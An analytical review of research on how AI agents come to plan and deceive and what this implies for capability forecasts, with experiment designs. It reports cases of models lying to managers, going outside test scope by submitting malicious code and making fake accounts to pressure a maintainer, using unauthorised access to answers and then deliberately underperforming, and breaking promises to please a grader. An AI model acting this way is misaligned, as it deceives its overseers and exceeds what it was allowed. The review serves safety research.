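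An agent can break a declaration without having lied, though. It might sincerely plan to attack a weak neighbour, then call off the attack because the neighbour has built up its army. To distinguish lies from changes of plan, the experimenters would need to know what the agent intended when it made the declaration.

The effect of scarcity on lying is also unclear. The first set of runs used six starting levels of the biosphere, but many of the scarcest worlds collapsed early, so the main comparisons used only the three most plentiful levels. In a separate test, agents that could see how much of the biosphere remained used it up more slowly and lied less. Knowing about a shortage therefore doesn't necessarily make agents more dishonest.

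The false food warning in *TerraLingua* is closer to an ordinary lie because it describes the world, not the writer's plans. Notes there outlast the agents that write them, so a false note could mislead agents that never met the writer. But this is a single incident, and the agent may have been mistaken about the food.

### Which kind each experiment shows

| Experiment | Kind of deception | What changed |
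|---|---|---|
| Floreano and colleagues | Evolved misleading signal | Weights, through selection |
| Mitri and colleagues | Concealment by reflex | Weights, through selection |
| Aitchison and colleagues | Learned misleading behaviour, possibly by reflex | Weights, through reward |
| *Evolving Deception* | Probably planned lies | Written instructions |
| Onyame and colleagues | Concealment, with planned lies in at least some runs | Prompts and team structure |
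| Bhandary and colleagues | Unclear, because agents may have changed their plans | Prompts |

The hidden-role game is the hardest to classify. During training, a separate part of each agent estimated what other players believed about it, and red's bonus depended on those estimates. But the finished agent doesn't need that part to play. Red may have learned habits that happen to mislead blue, much as Mugan and MacIver's habit-driven prey followed routes that planners had found.

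The language models provide the best evidence of planned lies. When Gemini was given no advice on whether to be honest in the bidding arena, it chose deception in its written reflections in 80% of turns. The bidders later recognised all of their own false statements, which makes simple error unlikely. In one of the insider-trading runs, Llama 3.1 70B reasoned privately that the manager was asking whether it had known about the merger, decided to deny it, and then told her that its algorithms had spotted the opportunity.

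A model's written reasoning doesn't always guide what it does, so a stronger test would change what the manager knows. If she said she had already read the message containing the tip, a denial could no longer fool her. A model that plans its lies around her beliefs should then stop denying it, while one that is repeating a familiar excuse might not.

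## What the evidence implies for forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Changing what a manager knows could show whether today's models plan their lies, but forecasters want to know when models will first be able to do something dangerous. AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will respond as their models become more capable. These frameworks generally treat a capability as dangerous if, without added safeguards, it could let a model cause severe harm or help someone else cause it. Common examples are helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research.

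Planning is usually a part of dangerous capabilities rather than one of them. A cyberattack takes many steps, and some lies only work if the liar predicts how the victim will react. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists planning as one of three abilities that deception requires, along with perceiving the situation and being able to act on it. But the paper defines deception by its effects, and Floreano and colleagues' robots misled their rivals with almost no capacity for planning. A forecaster should therefore decide in advance which kind of deception, planned or unplanned, a forecast is about.

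### Four premises

To bring a forecast forward because of harsh selection, a forecaster has to accept four premises:

1. Harsh selection speeds up adaptation.
2. What it speeds up includes planning, world models or deception.
3. The training of frontier models, the most capable ones, contains harsh selection episodes.
4. The effect is large and regular enough to change a date.

Harsh selection sometimes speeds up adaptation, but it can also slow it down. Harsher dilution helped Izutsu and colleagues' bacteria, which grew back fully every day. It wiped out most of Vogwill and colleagues' populations, which could not grow back fully. Random extinctions made Lehman and Miikkulainen's robots more evolvable only when the search rewarded variety. Reinforcement learning on language models mostly rewards a high score rather than variety, so a forecaster can't assume that harsh selection would help.

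The claim that harshness speeds up planning, modelling or deception has the least support. None of the experiments that varied the severity of selection looked inside the agents for a plan or a world model. Heesom-Green and colleagues got their larger networks by starting from stable conditions. Floreano and colleagues' robots sent misleading signals because of a conflict of interest, not harsher selection. The language models in *Evolving Deception* were making false claims before they evolved.

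The theoretical case for variety is stronger than the case for hardship, since the toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts that varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. The threat of shutdown made Onyame and colleagues' teams more deceptive, but without changing any weights. Chen and colleagues likewise list environmental pressure as a trigger for deception in finished models, separately from the incentives that models face in training.

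Whether frontier training contains episodes of harsh selection depends on what counts as the population. If the population is a model's outputs, such episodes are routine. In rejection sampling, for example, developers generate many answers and train the model on the good ones. Keeping one answer in 20 removes 95% of the population. But developers have used such methods for years, so any forecast that extrapolates from recent progress already includes their effect.

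If the population consists of models, there is little sign of harsh selection. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) outlines three stages of training: pretraining on text from the web, further training on high-quality text and worked reasoning, and reinforcement learning across about a million environments. It describes no stage in which agents compete for scarce resources or lose their place in a population. In some recent recipes, developers train several specialists from one model, then combine them instead of culling them, by training a single student on what all of them can do.

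Developers don't publish everything, so some may already use a harsh multi-agent training stage. They certainly have enough compute for one. Lambert says reinforcement learning now generally uses more compute than pretraining. Beam's developers, for example, pretrained the model on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, at least 1.7 times as much chip time.

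Even a real speed-up might not change a date by much. Suppose that a harsh stage reduces the compute needed for a capability by a share s, and that the compute available for a training run grows by a factor of g each year. The capability then arrives earlier by

12 × log(1/(1 − s)) / log g months.

If available compute triples every year, a 10% saving in compute brings the date forward by about five weeks and a 50% saving by nearly eight months. Nobody has measured this saving for planning. Harshness has also had irregular effects on other traits, and only one of the extinction intervals that Lehman and Miikkulainen tested clearly helped on both robot tasks.

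### What models can already do

The strongest models of 2026 already plan and carry out long tasks, and they have deceived people in tests. Developers trained them with pretraining and reinforcement learning, without any publicly known stage of harsh competition between agents.

In one serious example from July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model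 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off.

Fake accounts are useful only because of what the maintainer will conclude from them, so creating them looks more like a planned lie than a reflex. But the model's own reasoning is a poor guide to what it understood. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were not real people, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

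UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model attempted such attacks more often than its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A model can also deceive by hiding how capable it is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case Anthropic documented, in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might have looked suspicious.

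These cases show that models can acquire these abilities without harsh selection, though harsh selection might have produced them sooner. A forecaster therefore shouldn't expect a capability to arrive late just because a developer's training is gentle. Models can already plan and deceive, but it is still uncertain how far ahead they can plan, how reliably they do it and how often they deceive.

### Does more reinforcement learning make models less honest?

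No study of a frontier model has varied the harshness of its training. The closest evidence comes from Højmark and colleagues, who studied the amount of training by comparing four checkpoints, or saved copies, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to increase capabilities and included no safety training.

They were looking for reward-seeking, which they define as how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) contrasts this with reward-hacking, getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, even though it has no concept of reward. A model can be reward-seeking even when it behaves well, for example if it decides not to cheat because a grader might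 notice. That makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because the model can look honest for as long as it expects honesty to score well.

To measure it, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party prefers the opposite. For instance, the grader might like single quotation marks around text and OpenAI's leadership double ones.
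2. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how often each used single quotation marks.

If the first copy used them 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 40 percentage points. The second party is there because a helpful model that learned only about the grader might assume users wanted the same thing. The four parties formed six pairs. Three choices of coding style and two directions for each pair made 36 trained copies per checkpoint, or 144 in all.

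On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whichever party opposed it. How they resolved conflicts between the other parties changed little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and smaller and less certain on the other two.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using it. This is how often the earliest and latest checkpoints broke the promise:

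| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 70 |

According to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite in both cases. The last column follows from the percentages. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 87% is odds of 6.7 and 9% is odds of about 0.1. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, also showed a small gap early and a large one late.

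In one transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and decided to make the promise and break it, which fits the definition of a planned lie. The numbers alone don't show how common such reasoning was, or that the model was pursuing anything beyond the grader's approval. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the same team, distinguishes models that want approval for its own sake from models that seek it now to achieve something else later. The second kind would have to plan much further ahead, and the method can't tell the two apart. According to the follow-up, the first kind better describes current models.

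The researchers checked that the method could recover preferences they already knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it ranked the grader slightly above users for the version trained to please users. The method also gave an average gap of 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, compared with 33 points for the original.

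All the o3 results come from a single training run, so they can't show how much the trend would vary between runs. The one published attempt to repeat the finding on another model did not reproduce the increase. vigji reported that attempt on 4 December 2026 as a project for a course called ARENA, having applied the same approach to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning.

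The two results could differ for several reasons:

- **Starting point.** Interconnects' *Olmo 3* explains that two of the three main versions of Olmo 3 learned partly from the outputs of other leading models before reinforcement learning. They may have picked up habits from those models, which would leave less for reinforcement learning to change.
- **Variety of training.** If Olmo's training was less varied than o3's, the toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts a weaker effect.
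- **Weak recall.** *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* warns that it is easy to train a model on too few documents. It can then state the grader's preferences when asked, but doesn't think of them during a task. A reward-seeking model would look indifferent to the grader.
- **Training method.** Højmark and colleagues adjusted all the weights of the o3 checkpoints, while vigji's published materials include adapters, which are small sets of added weights. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Højmark and colleagues also used adapters with gpt-oss-120b and found large gaps.
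- **Chance.** The o3 trend may be peculiar to that run.

Olmo 3 does respond to reinforcement learning in related ways. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* describes two versions of its 32-billion-parameter model that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The version with more training mentioned about twice as often that it might be in a test. This makes it less likely that the model was too limited to think about oversight, although noticing a test is not the same as trying to please the grader. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a smaller Olmo model became misaligned in an experiment on reward hacking. The behavior that training rewards may matter more than the amount of training.

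The follow-up to the o3 study proposes similarly that reward-seeking grows whenever a model sees a conflict between what its developers want and what earns reward. If that is right, the cause is a conflict of interest, as with the robots, rather than the severity of selection.

The evidence that training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people is also weaker than it first appeared. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reexamined the original study in one setting and found that problems with the set-up explained all of the reward-hacking in simulation, but it did not repeat the experiments with human judges. Forecasters should therefore give limited weight to a trend seen in one run of o3 until someone finds it in other models.

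### How much to update

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that some dangerous capability will appear within a year, and then learns that a developer has added a harsh multi-agent stage to its training. The size of the update depends on the likelihood ratio:

(chance of this news if the capability will appear within a year) / (chance of this news if it won't).

A 20% chance is odds of 0.25. A ratio of 1.2 raises the odds to 0.30, which is a 23% chance, and a ratio of 3 raises them to 0.75, or 43%. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

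| Chance before the news | After, with a ratio of 1.2 | After, with a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 14% |
| 20% | 23% | 43% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% |

The two ratios imply very different dates. If the chance were the same every year, an annual chance of 20% would put the median arrival 3.1 years away, 23% would put it 2.6 years away, and 43% only 1.2 years away.

The ratios also imply different beliefs about how much the stage changes the capability's chance of appearing. If the forecaster had given such a stage a 10% probability, a ratio of 3 means that the capability has a 43% chance of appearing with the stage and a 17% chance without it. With a ratio of 1.2, the chances are 23% and just under 20%.

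The evidence could justify a ratio of about 1.2, but not 3. The news settles whether this developer's training contains harsh episodes, which leaves three premises. A forecaster might give a 60% chance that the stage speeds up adaptation, a 30% chance that any speed-up extends to the capability in question, and a 50% chance that the effect is then large enough to matter. Multiplying these gives 9%. If the ratio is 3 when all three premises hold and 1 otherwise, the overall ratio is

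0.09 × 3 + 0.91 × 1 = 1.18.

The three percentages are judgements, and someone else could reasonably choose others. But even a ratio of 2 would require a 50% chance that all three premises are true, or about 80% for each. Nothing in the experiments supports 80% for the claim that harshness speeds up planning.

Details of the stage could move the ratio in either direction. If almost every attempt fails, the model learns little and the stage wastes compute that ordinary training could have used, so the ratio might fall below 1. A higher ratio would be reasonable if the stage adds many new tasks and opponents of suitable difficulty, but the gain would come from the variety and the suitable difficulty rather than the harshness. For forecasts of how often a model will deceive, whether agents can gain by misleading someone matters more than how many agents the stage eliminates.

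A developer that can afford an additional training stage may also have more compute and researchers than its competitors. If so, news of the stage would be evidence of faster progress even if the stage itself did nothing. A forecaster who has already accounted for the developer's resources should not count them again.

### The experiment that would help most

To find out whether a higher ratio is warranted, researchers would have to vary only the severity of selection and test for planning and deception throughout training. Small agents in a simple game would be the best place to start, because they begin with no ability to plan and need so little compute that researchers could train them many times.

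The experiment could have seven groups. One would train under gentle conditions. Three would face dangers that agents could avoid by looking ahead, such as a predator visible from a distance, severe enough to eliminate 25%, 50% or 90% of agents per round. The other three would lose the same shares at random. If harshness itself speeds up the emergence of planning, agents should learn to plan sooner in all six harsh groups than in the gentle one. If harshness has this effect only when foresight saves lives, agents should learn to plan sooner only in the three groups with avoidable dangers.

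All seven groups would need the same total compute, including the compute used on agents that later die. Otherwise, a population that keeps replacing dead agents could seem to learn quickly just because it had more training. The tasks would also have to be equally varied, since variety alone could favour planning.

Each group would need many runs with different random seeds, because some runs never develop planning and others develop it early by luck. With two groups of equal size, a standard approximation for the number of runs in which planning has to appear is

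4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln h)²,

where h is how many times faster planning emerges in one group than in the other. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

| How much faster planning emerges | Successful runs needed across both groups |
|---|---|
| 6 times | 10 |
| 2 times | 65 |
| 1.2 times | About 940 |

An experiment with five runs per group could therefore find an effect as large as the one world size had on the beach, but would probably miss a doubling. To detect a doubling, the seven groups would need at least 33 runs each, or 231 altogether, which is more than researchers could do with frontier models. If planning emerged within 50 million steps, as it did in Bush and colleagues' Sokoban player, the 231 runs would take about as many steps as training that player in full 46 times.

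At every checkpoint, the researchers would copy the agents, freeze their weights and test them in the same mild world, with no memories of the harsh one. This would separate what selection had changed from what hardship only elicited. They could test for planning by finding and altering the routes an agent has stored, as Bush and colleagues did, and for planned deception by changing what a rival knows. The main result would be how much compute each group needed before its agents passed, estimated with a method that includes the runs in which they never passed.

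A smaller version could then use language models. The version of Olmo 3 that goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning would be a good starting point because it skips the stage of learning from other models' reasoning. The researchers would need to measure planning and deception before and during the harsh stage, because pretraining alone may provide some of both. Testing only at the beginning and end could be misleading, because a behavior can rise and fall in between. In *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the share of answers that mentioned a possible test was about 1% in pretraining, rose when the model learned from examples, fell sharply when it learned from preferences between pairs of answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning.

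If the groups with visible predators needed half as much compute to start planning as the gentle group, and the language models showed a similar reduction, a forecaster could defend a ratio well above 1.2 for developers who train this way. If only the small agents benefited, the result would be weak evidence about models that learn to plan from human writing.
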